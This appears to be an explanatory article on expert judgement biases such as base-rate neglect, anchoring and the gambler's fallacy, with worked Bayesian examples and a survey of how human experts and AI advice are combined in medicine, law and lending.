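# Expert judgement biases and the performance of human-AI teams

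## Heuristics, biases and the ways an expert and an AI can share a decision

Doctors, judges, loan officers and many other professionals spend much of their working day estimating things they cannot observe directly, such as whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour or whether a defendant will turn up for trial. In the 1970s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, then at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, began to show that many of the errors in such estimates are regular enough to predict. Software now makes many of the same estimates, sometimes more accurately, and this has led to a second body of research on these professionals. Usually the software advises and the professional decides. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments, and in more than 95% of the systems they covered, a human made the final decision after seeing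 the AI's output. Errors that psychologists first found in people working alone therefore also affect how people use a machine's advice, and whether the two together do better than either would alone.

### Three shortcuts

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard judgement with an easier one. For example, someone judging how probable something is may instead judge how typical it looks, and may not notice the swap. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described three heuristics in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They wrote that heuristics take little effort and usually work, but that the errors they produce tend to be systematic.

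Representativeness is judging probability by resemblance. Tversky and Kahneman's example is Steve, a shy, tidy, helpful man with a passion for detail. Asked whether he is more likely to be a librarian or a farmer, people say librarian because he sounds like one. But there are many more farmers than librarians, and a sensible estimate has to account for that. How common something is in the group a case comes from is its base rate, and giving it too little weight is base-rate neglect.

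Tversky and Kahneman tested for neglect of base rates with short personality sketches. They told one group of subjects that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. By their calculation, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high in the first group, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers. Subjects used the proportions correctly when they had no sketch. When they read about "Dick", a married man of thirty whose description had no bearing on the question, they put the chance that he was an engineer at one half, whatever the mix in the pool.

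The availability heuristic is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A driver who passes an overturned car will, for a while, think accidents are more likely, though the road is no more dangerous than before. People may judge the risk of a heart attack in middle age by recalling cases among their acquaintances, which works fairly well unless those acquaintances are unusual.

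Anchoring is the tendency for a number or answer seen first to pull later judgements towards it, as an asking price does with a house buyer. Tversky and Kahneman showed the effect with an irrelevant number. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, then asked whether the percentage of United Nations countries that were African was above or below the wheel's number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45 in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

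An AI that shows "85%" beside a scan gives the expert a number, as the wheel of fortune did in Tversky and Kahneman's anchoring experiment, but the AI's number is informative. The expert is usually right to move towards it, and any error lies in how far they move. Training does not make people immune to these biases, since Tversky and Kahneman found that researchers with extensive statistical training made similar mistakes when they judged by intuition.

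### Bias and noise

Bias here means error that leans in the same direction across cases, so that someone who knows about it can predict it. Noise is scatter in judgements of the same case, with no fixed direction. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat error in judgement as a mixture of the two. They illustrate the difference with a shooting range in an extract that Maria Shriver published as *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*. A biased team's shots land consistently to one side of the bull's-eye, while a noisy team's shots land all around it, so an onlooker has little idea where the next one will go.

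If one measures error by its square, the two parts simply add:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a lump measures 20 mm and five doctors put it at 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 mm. Their average is 26 mm, so the bias is 6 mm and its square is 36. The readings scatter around 26 with an average squared distance of 8. The average squared error is 44, which is 36 plus 8. Averaging the five readings removes the scatter but leaves the bias. Subtracting 6 mm from every reading does the reverse. An AI trained on readings like these can learn the bias too.

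### A screening test, worked twice

Base-rate neglect is easiest to see in a problem with a known answer. Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, call the mammography problem the most famous of its kind. In their version, 1% of women who attend routine screening have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of those cases but wrongly flags 10% of the women without the disease. The task is to find the probability that a woman with a positive result has breast cancer.

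Bayes' rule gives the answer. It divides the probability of being ill and testing positive by the probability of testing positive for any reason:

P(ill, given a positive test) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) = 0.008 / 0.107 ≈ 7.5%

That is far lower than most people expect, physicians included. Counts make the reason easier to see. Of 1,000 women, 10 are ill and 8 of them test positive; the other 990 are healthy and 99 of them test positive too. So 8 of the 107 women with a positive result are ill. In the 1990s, the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made this kind of restatement central to a countermovement to the heuristics and biases programme. Bruckmaier and colleagues describe two resulting camps, one holding that people reason poorly about probability and the other that people reason much better once they have the information in a form they can use. Meta-analyses confirm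 that such counts help, but they do not settle the argument, because doctors at work rarely get the numbers in this form.

The same sum is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for divided by the probability against. Before the test the odds of illness are 1 to 99, and the natural logarithm of 1/99 is −4.60. A positive result is eight times as likely in an ill woman as in a healthy one (0.80 against 0.10), and the logarithm of 8 is 2.08. Bayes' rule now consists of one addition:

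−4.60 + 2.08 = −2.52

which converts back to odds of 8 to 99, or 7.5%. A negative result, by the same method, subtracts 1.50 and brings the probability down to about 0.2%.

On this scale, someone who neglects the base rate leaves out the −4.60, starts from zero, or even odds, and finishes at 2.08, or 89%. With the base rate included, a second positive result from a test with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first test's, adds another 2.08 and raises the probability to 39%. If the second test reads the same blurred image as the first, it adds less, and an expert who adds the full 2.08 becomes too confident.

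The Bayesian benchmark is the probability a person would reach by combining all the available evidence according to Bayes' rule. For an expert with an AI, it starts from the log-odds that the expert's own evidence supports and adds the change that the AI's output justifies for someone who already has that evidence. Researchers cannot see the evidence in an expert's head, so they have to estimate the benchmark. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, estimated it for radiologists reading chest X-rays. They paired each radiologist's report made without the AI with the AI's prediction, and estimated from the data how likely the condition was for each combination.

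Extra information cannot, on average, harm someone who combines it correctly with what they already know, because they can always ignore it. An expert who does worse with an AI's advice than without it has misjudged what the advice is worth or how it fits with what they already knew.

Whether a doctor should act depends on the harm of each kind of error as well as the probability of illness. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, the radiologist acts when the odds of illness exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a missed cancer is twenty times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, the threshold is 1 to 20, and the woman with the positive mammogram is above it, with odds of 8 to 99. Calling her back may therefore be the right decision even if the doctor wrongly believes that she probably has cancer.

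### Calibration and ranking

There are two common ways of scoring a set of probabilities, and experts or AIs can do well on one while failing the other.

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated doctor gives patients a 30% chance of pneumonia, about 30% of them have it. Tversky and Kahneman collected studies in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained some unknown quantity. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but in most of the studies it did so about 30% of the time. They attributed this partly to anchoring, in which people start from a best guess and do not move far enough from it in either direction. People rarely discover the fault on their own, because hardly anyone keeps a tally of their predictions grouped by the probability they assigned.

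The way a question is asked also affects how confident people are. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people asked to name a value with a given chance of being exceeded were overconfident. Others, who were given those same values and asked for the odds of their being exceeded, were too cautious.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen ill case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. Coin-flipping scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.0. In 72% of random pairs of one ill and one healthy woman (0.80 × 0.90), the screening test ranks the two correctly, with the ill woman testing positive and the healthy one negative. In another 26% they get the same result. Adding half of those ties gives an AUC of 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85, which happens to be the figure Agarwal and colleagues report for their chest X-ray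 algorithm.

So a test with an AUC of 0.85 can produce positives that are wrong more than nine times in ten, because AUC does not depend on the base rate. If 30% of the women were ill, the AUC would be the same, but a positive result would mean a 77% chance of illness.

AUC also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are the right size. If a well-calibrated doctor halved every estimate, the AUC would stay the same because the ranking would not change, but the estimates would no longer be calibrated. If 1% of the women at the screening have cancer, a doctor who told each of them that her risk was 1% would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUC of 0.5, because identical estimates can't distinguish the women who have cancer from those who don't.

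### Five ways to divide the work

Most of the research compares some or all of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What happens to a case | Who gives the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | The expert judges it without the AI's output | The expert |
| AI alone | Nobody reviews the AI's output | The AI |
| Assisted expert | The expert sees the AI's output, then decides | The expert |
| Sorting rule | A rule sends it to the expert or to the AI | Whichever of the two receives it |
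| Merging formula | Expert and AI judge it separately | A formula that combines the two judgements |

The main argument for having an expert decide with AI assistance is that the expert has private information, meaning knowledge about a case that the AI lacks. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, the algorithm saw only the X-ray, whereas radiologists normally also have the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. But the expert has to combine this information with the AI's output mentally, and anchoring and base-rate neglect affect that step.

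A sorting rule gives each case to one party. For each value of the AI's prediction, the rule of Agarwal and colleagues chooses the option with the lowest combined cost of expected errors and the radiologist's time. If the AI is nearly certain that a patient is healthy, paying a radiologist to check may not be worth it. The rule can also send a case to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction, so sorting can include assisted decisions as one of its options. In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) keep the human as the decision-maker in every case and use a rule only to decide whether to show the supporting information. They define the value of that information as the expected error without it minus the expected error with it, which is negative in some cases.

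A formula for merging the two judgements can be very simple. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, consider one that flags a case only if the human and the AI both flag it, and another that flags it if either does. Suppose that each party, like the screening test, catches 80% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy, and that they err independently. The first rule then catches 64% of the ill and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy, while the second catches 96% and wrongly flags 19%.

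Which is better depends on the base rate. Where 60% of cases are ill, the lax rule is right 90% of the time, a single judge 84% and the strict rule 78%. Where 1% are ill, the strict rule is right almost 99% of the time and the lax one 81%. (Flagging nobody would be right 99% of the time in that population, which says something about plain accuracy as a yardstick when illness is rare.)

More elaborate formulas learn their weights from past cases. Agarwal and colleagues combined the radiologist's report and the AI's prediction using logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, built a model that accounts for the different ways people and machines express confidence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts a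 Bayesian model of this type and includes a term for the correlation between human and machine judgments.

A merging formula needs both the expert's and the machine's judgement on every case, so unlike a sorting rule it saves no expert time. It also needs the expert to report honestly. Agarwal and colleagues point out that experts may start to distort what they report if they know it will be combined with a machine's prediction.

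### Beating the expert, and beating both

Suppose an expert working alone gets 70% of cases right, an AI gets 80%, and the expert with the AI's help gets 76%. The collaboration has improved on the expert alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues call human augmentation, but it has not achieved complementarity, a result better than both the expert alone and the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues define complementarity as two separate conditions, beating the human and beating the AI, and a team can meet either without the other. Vaccaro and colleagues call complementarity "synergy", and *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) uses the term "complementary team performance".

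When the AI is the stronger of the two, it is easier for the team to outperform the expert alone than to achieve complementarity, which means outperforming both. Steyvers and Kumar (2023) note in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that a person could outperform the expert by always following the AI, and ask why, legal and ethical reasons aside, the person should then be involved. Those reasons can be decisive. Where the law requires a human to decide, the expert alone is the right comparison, and complementarity is a bonus.

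Whether an expert and an AI can together outperform either one alone (complementarity) depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no cases both are right on 60, only the expert is right on 10, only the AI is right on 20, and both are wrong on 10. The expert alone then gets 70 right and the AI alone gets 80. Always choosing the correct answer when they disagree would give 90. An expert who keeps her own correct answer on 6 of her 10 cases and adopts the AI's on 14 of its 20 gets 60 + 6 + 14 = 80, the same as the AI alone. If the AI were also right on all 70 cases the expert gets right, choosing between their answers could never beat the AI. With more than two possible answers there is slightly more room for improvement, because a team can settle on an answer that neither party proposed at first (*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*,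 2026).

A human-AI team can fall short because combining the two judgements offered no gain or because the expert used the AI's advice poorly. Steyvers and Kumar suggest distinguishing these cases by combining the independent judgements statistically and comparing the result with the assisted expert's performance. If the statistical combination outperforms both the expert and the AI alone but the assisted expert does not, a gain was possible and the expert did not use the advice well enough to achieve it.

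Deferral means leaving a decision to the other party, and the term regularly causes confusion in this literature because either party can defer. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, recommend that people question an AI rather than defer to it, where deferring means that the person leaves the decision to the AI. In machine learning, the AI usually defers to the person. "Learning to defer", which *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, means training a system to choose which cases it decides and which it passes to a human. In Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 version, the system learns a predictor together with a "rejector" that picks the cases to hand over. A high deferral rate can therefore mean that a radiologist accepts nearly everything the software proposes, or that the software sends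 nearly everything to the radiologist.

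## Judgement errors that persist in trained experts

Dividing cases between an expert and an AI works better when someone knows where the expert tends to go wrong. A known bias is useful for this if it appears in a recognisable kind of case. Researchers have found several such biases in doctors, judges and loan officers working without AI.

### Doctors and positive test results

In 1978 Ward Casscells and two colleagues asked 20 students, 20 junior doctors and 20 senior doctors at Harvard Medical School's teaching hospitals how likely it is that a person who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. The answer is about 2%, because out of 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones will test positive alongside the one who is ill. Eleven of the 60 answered correctly. The most common answer, given by 27 of them, was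 95%.

Arjun Manrai and colleagues repeated the question in 2014 with 61 doctors, hospital staff and medical students. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reported that 14 got it right. The most common answer was again 95%, given by 27 people both times. The question doesn't state what share of ill people the test detects, so a careful reader has to assume that it detects them all. If it detects fewer, the correct answer is below 2%.

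Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, looked at the decision whether to biopsy a breast lump. He reported that about 95 in 100 physicians put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram near 75%, when the figures he had given them implied about 8%.

Doctors who answer this way neglect the base rate and judge the patient by how well a positive result fits the disease, which is representativeness. Some may instead make the error described in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, mistaking the share of ill people who test positive for the share of people with positive results who are ill. Either way the estimate is too high, and the error grows as the disease gets rarer. In the mammography problem, someone who ignores the base rate says 89% after a positive result, which is 81 points too high if 1% of women are ill but only 12 points too high if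 30% are.

Doctors also overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. Discover's *What happens when medical physicians miscalculate probabilities* describes an experiment in which 215 physicians estimated, for example, the chance that a growth in a patient's lung was cancer, the chance that a biopsy would detect it, and the chance of both. If the first two chances are each 60%, the chance of both is 36%. Yet 78.1% of the physicians rated the combination as more likely than at least one of its parts. The error remained even when they estimated the parts first, which should prompt anyone who knows the multiplication rule to use it. This error matters most when a plan needs several things to go right.

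### The same facts as counts of people

Gerd Gigerenzer objects that such questions mostly test whether doctors can handle an awkward notation. People learn how common things are by meeting cases one at a time. A count such as "8 of the 107 women who test positive" already accounts for the base rate, but a reader given percentages has to factor it in.

In 1998, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 48 German doctors four diagnostic problems, some in percentages and some in counts. The doctors were right 10% of the time with percentages and 46% with counts. Those who saw the mammogram problem in percentages put the chance that a woman with a positive result had cancer at anywhere from 1% to 90%, and Gigerenzer writes that 90% was the most frequent answer. Their judgements were therefore noisy as well as biased, and two women with identical results could have come away with opposite impressions.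 Gigerenzer adds that the doctors should not have needed to do the calculation, because researchers have repeatedly published the accuracy of mammography. Only about one in ten women with a positive screening result has cancer.

Counts helped the doctors a great deal, but more than half of their answers were still wrong. The gain is smaller among people in general. When Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs pooled the experiments in 2017, about 4% of answers were correct with percentages and about 24% with counts. The format therefore explains much of the error, but much of it remains when people are given counts.

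### Judges and irrelevant numbers

Anchoring is harder to attribute to notation, since a number of months or dollars is easy to understand. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) describes three experiments in which legal professionals in Germany read the file of an invented criminal case and then considered a sentencing demand that carried no information. The demand came from an irrelevant source in one experiment, participants knew it was random in another, and they produced it themselves by throwing dice in the third.

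Kahneman retold the dice experiment in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The defendant was a shoplifter, and the experimenters had loaded the dice so that they always came up 3 or 9. Participants said whether they would give her more or fewer months than the dice showed, then named a sentence. Those who had rolled a 9 gave eight months on average, and those who had rolled a 3 gave five. To measure the pull, one divides the gap between the answers by the gap between the anchors:

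(8 − 5) / (9 − 3) = 0.5

A value of 0 would mean that the dice had no effect, and a value of 1 would mean that people repeated the number they rolled. The same calculation for the wheel of fortune in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36, so on this measure the lawyers were no more resistant than students guessing about the United Nations. Englich and colleagues also found that expertise and experience did not reduce the effect. They suggest that a high number brings to mind the facts of the case that would justify a high sentence.

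A baseless claim about what a case is worth can also influence American judges. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich (2001) asked federal magistrate judges to award damages to a badly injured plaintiff. Some of the judges first had to rule on a motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. Almost all of them correctly rejected the motion. The judges who ruled on it still awarded less, an average of $882,000 compared with $1,249,000 among judges who had not seen it.

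Judgements always shift towards the number, and the shift is strong where the scale has no natural unit, as with months in prison or dollars for pain. Both experiments used written cases with no real defendant, so the exact size of the effect in court is uncertain. A review of the legal experiments, quoted in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, found the effect somewhat weaker in criminal cases than in civil ones. It also found that a defendant who responds with a low number does little to offset the first one.

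### Judges and loan officers who expect alternation

After four heads in a row, many people feel tails is due. Tversky and Kahneman traced this belief, the gambler's fallacy, to representativeness, because a run of heads does not look like what a fair coin would produce. Someone who judges a series of unrelated cases can make the same mistake by expecting a weak case to follow a strong one.

The economists Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for it in 150,357 decisions by 357 American asylum judges between 1985 and 2013. The setting suits the question because each court assigns cases to its judges at random, and the judges take them in the order they arrived. One ruling should therefore tell nobody anything about the next. The economists estimated

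chance of a grant now = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the last case was a grant, 0 if not) + controls

where the controls include the applicant's nationality, the time of day and how often the judge and the rest of the court had recently granted asylum. For a judge who looks only at the merits, β₁ is zero.

Across all decisions, judges were only 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case. But many judges grant or refuse nearly everyone from certain countries, so the previous case can hardly influence them. Without those judges, the difference was 1.1 points. Among the remaining judges, it was 3.3 points when the two cases fell on the same day and were of the same type (both begun by the applicant, or both by the government). After two grants in a row, a judge was 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum than after two refusals, compared with an average grant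 rate of 29%. The effect was about three times as large when the two applicants had the same nationality.

The share of rulings changed by the previous case can be calculated from β₁, the difference between a judge's grant rate after a grant and after a refusal. Suppose a judge grants 40% of cases and β₁ is −3.3 points. Her grant rate is then 38.0% after a grant and 41.3% after a refusal, which are shifts of 2.0 and 1.3 points. Weighting the shifts by how often each occurs gives 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.3, or about 1.6% of rulings. Chen and colleagues get the same figure for this group of judges.

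The pattern does not fit well with the judges keeping to a private quota. Under a quota, a grant followed by a refusal should have the same effect as a refusal followed by a grant, since each uses up one place, but in the data only the most recent ruling mattered much. A contrast effect, in which a moderate claim looks weak after a strong one, is harder to rule out, and the economists say they cannot fully do so.

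Researchers can check loan decisions against outcomes, because a loan either defaults or it doesn't, but nobody can say which asylum rulings were correct. Chen and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper in which Indian loan officers, with an average of ten years in banking, judged real past applications, six per session. The experimenters shuffled the files and told the officers so. They also told them that about two-thirds of the loans in the pool were good. The officers were right about 65% of the time.

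Loan officers who received a flat payment for every approval, good or bad, were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had just approved one. Among officers whose approval rates were neither very high nor very low, the drop was 23 points, enough to reverse 9% of decisions. When pay depended on accuracy, the drop in this middle group shrank to about 5 points. Flat pay gave officers no financial reason to be careful, but the original experimenters chose it to mimic the weak incentives of real loan officers in India.

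The gambler's fallacy makes experts less likely to repeat their previous decision, especially in close calls. Baseball umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had called the previous pitch a strike, and the effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the strike zone. The effect was weaker among more experienced asylum judges and among loan officers who spent more time on a file. This is consistent with experts relying more on their expectations about the next case when the evidence is less clear.

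### Doctors and the typical heart attack

The largest field study of these biases examined how emergency doctors decide which patients to test for a blocked coronary artery, using a stress test or catheterization. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) analyzed 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained an algorithm to predict whether testing would lead to treatment, using 16,405 facts available at the start of each visit, such as past diagnoses and laboratory results.

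The researchers used the algorithm to find groups of patients whom doctors may have misjudged, then checked what happened to those patients. They did not assume that the algorithm was right when it disagreed with a doctor, because the doctor can see the patient and the heart tracing. When they added the tracing to the model for patients who had one, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them.

Doctors tested too many low-risk patients. In the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, testing cost $1.35 million per year of life saved. Across all tested patients, 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved. Doctors also left some high-risk patients untested. About 0.15% of untested patients were in the top tenth of the risk scale, and 15.6% of these had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. The rules emergency doctors use call for testing at a risk of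 2%.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer tested whether doctors knew of the danger but thought these patients too frail to treat. They removed everyone who had received a heart tracing, a cheap and harmless test that doctors give even on slight suspicion. The rate among the remaining high-risk patients was still 4.3%. Staff on some shifts also tested more than others, and high-risk patients who happened to arrive on the shifts with the most testing were about a third less likely to die within a year.

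To find out what had misled the doctors, the two researchers built separate risk scores from different kinds of information and checked which ones predicted testing after controlling for the patient's full predicted risk. Doctors gave too much weight to symptoms and a little too much to age and sex, which are salient facts that they see first. They gave too little to old laboratory results and vital signs. Patients who complained of chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk.

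Salience was only part of it. For each symptom they computed a ratio:

representativeness = P(symptom, given a blockage) / P(symptom, given no blockage)

Nine symptoms, including chest pain, had a ratio above 1, meaning they were more common in patients with a blockage than in other patients. Once the analysis included a score built from those nine, the score for symptoms in general no longer predicted testing. In the model, the doctor multiplies the correct probability by a factor that grows with this ratio. But Bayes' rule has already used the ratio to reach the correct probability, so the doctor counts a symptom typical of a blockage more than once. If 2% of patients have a blockage and a symptom is five times as common in them as in other patients, the correct probability for a patient with the symptom is about 9%. If the extra factor were the square root of the ratio, the doctor would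 believe the probability was about 21%.

This bias leads doctors to overestimate the risk of patients with textbook symptoms and underestimate the risk of patients whose danger shows only in their history. Because the errors run in both directions, the bias is easier to locate than a general tendency to test too much. A campaign to cut waste may leave the bias unchanged or make it worse. Shifts that tested less cut testing of high-risk patients by about the same proportion as testing of low-risk patients.

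### When a simple rule is better

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also found that doctors' choices resembled the output of a simple model. They compared statistical models of varying size. The model that best predicted whom doctors tested used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted who had a blockage used 224. Doctors weighed most of the 49 about correctly but neglected many others that had little effect individually and a good deal together.

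Gigerenzer's second objection to the heuristics and biases programme, that ignoring information can be a strength, applies here. With Jean Czerlinski and Daniel Goldstein he tested a rule called "take the best" on 20 prediction problems, such as which of two cities has the higher homelessness rate. The rule checks one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides on the first that separates the two cities. Multiple regression, which weighs every clue, was more accurate on the data it was fitted to (77% correct against 75%). The simple rule was more accurate on new data (71% against 68%), because a model that estimates many weights from a few cases also fits chance patterns in those cases.

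One of Gigerenzer's favourite examples is a short series of yes-or-no questions that Lee Green and David Mehr built at a Michigan hospital in the 1990s to decide which patients with chest pain needed the coronary care unit. By his account, it outperformed both the doctors and a longer formula.

The two results are compatible because the amounts of data differed. The 20 problems provided little data for regression, whereas Mullainathan and Obermeyer had thousands of tested patients and a technique that discards useless variables. Their 224-variable model did better on patients it had never seen, which is Gigerenzer's standard. A doctor's shortcut can therefore be sensible for someone relying on memory and still omit information that a machine could use.

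### How well the findings have replicated

Psychologists have had to withdraw or shrink many well-known results since 2010, so it matters which of these have held up. The Many Labs project (2014) reran 13 published effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. All four of its anchoring questions produced a larger effect than the original, and a version of the gambler's fallacy also replicated, but the participants were mostly students and online volunteers. The best replication with medical staff is Manrai's, which matched Casscells' result 36 years later. Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked their own findings on 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients across the United States and again found both too much testing and too little, though this check lacked the laboratory data and the comparison between shifts. The dice experiments on sentencing had only a few dozen lawyers each, so the figure of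 0.5 is uncertain.

The most famous claim about tired experts has held up worst. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011) studied 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero during each session and returned to about 65% after a meal break. Newspapers reported that judges' rulings depended on what they had eaten.

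Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who win less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation. Andreas Glöckner (2016) pointed out that favourable rulings take longer. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will leave mainly short ones, which are mostly refusals, for the end of the session. His simulations showed that this habit alone could produce a large part of the drop. Fatigue may still play some role, but the near-zero figure does not measure it and should not be used to schedule how cases are shared with an AI. The asylum study provides stronger evidence because its judges did not choose the order of their cases and its analysis controlled for the time of day.

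### Regular surroundings and prompt feedback

Expert intuition can still be valuable. The psychologist Gary Klein spent years with fire commanders, who usually thought of one good plan and carried it out without comparing it with others. He and Kahneman, who had spent his career studying errors of judgement, worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and agreed on most points by the time they published their conclusions in 2009. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, defines skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something the expert has learned. This requires surroundings regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a broad consensus on this point since the 1990s.

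Feedback has to be accurate as well as quick for experts to learn from it. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients. His predictions were usually right because he was spreading the disease himself.

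Emergency doctors get only some of the feedback they need to learn from their decisions about heart tests. A test quickly shows them whether they were right to order it, but a patient they wrongly send home may collapse a week later and be taken to another hospital, so they may never learn of the mistake. This may help explain why experience improves their judgement but doesn't eliminate their errors. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's data, each extra year of practice was associated with slightly fewer tests for the lowest-risk patients and slightly more for the highest-risk ones.

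Nurses in neonatal intensive care are a clearer case of real skill. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and compiled a list of the signs they had noticed. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Sick infants do show early signs, and nurses soon learn whether they read them correctly.

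Stock traders get plenty of practice but have almost no regular patterns to learn from. If public information reliably showed that a share was going to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Some traders will still do well for a while by luck, and they can't feel the difference between luck and skill, since Kahneman and Klein find that lucky and skilled hunches come with much the same confidence. A trader may be good at predicting whether a company will sell more cars next year, and that real skill makes it harder for him and his clients to notice that he can't tell whether its shares are underpriced.

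## Experts against statistical rules

Psychologists have often assessed experts' skill by giving an expert and a formula the same facts about the same cases and checking which predicts better. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also treated patients, collected about 20 such comparisons in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. By "clinical" he meant that a person weighs the facts mentally, and by "statistical" that a formula or table combines them. The studies tested predictions of outcomes such as success in training and breaches of parole, and in nearly all of them the formula did as well as the experts or better.

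Later research has mostly agreed with Meehl. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly ahead in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. In most of the studies where experts did better, they had information that the formula lacked. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, although many professionals think their judgement matters most in interviews.

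### Crude formulas

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that the weights a formula gives to each fact matter surprisingly little, so a formula can outperform experts even without the best weights. At the University of Oregon, he compared ways of predicting how highly the faculty would rate graduate students a few years after admission. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A regression on test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38. Putting the three facts on a common scale and adding them with equal weight reached 0.48. The committee's figure is uncertain because it rests on only 23 students, but Dawes found the same pattern in other studies.

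| What the judges predicted | Judges | Model of each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

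Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan randomized only the size of the weights. They made sure that each fact counted in the right direction, so that higher grades always raised the prediction. Once the directions are right, different weights give similar answers. If two facts are unrelated to each other, a formula that counts the first double and one that counts the second double produce scores with a correlation of 0.80. Regression can improve on equal weights, but Dawes estimated that it needs 15 or 20 past cases for every fact in the formula.

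Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining it into an overall judgement. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors scored features on each slide and then rated overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined their feature scores did predict survival, though it still depended on doctors who could read the slides.

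### A model of the expert

For the table's second column of figures, researchers fitted a formula to an expert's own past judgements, without using the case outcomes, and then compared the formula's accuracy with the expert's. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, did this for 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read the scores of 861 psychiatric patients on a personality questionnaire and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For 25 of the 29, the formula agreed better with the patients' actual diagnoses than the psychologist did. When Goldberg built each formula from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the others, it was still more accurate than the psychologist 72% of the time.

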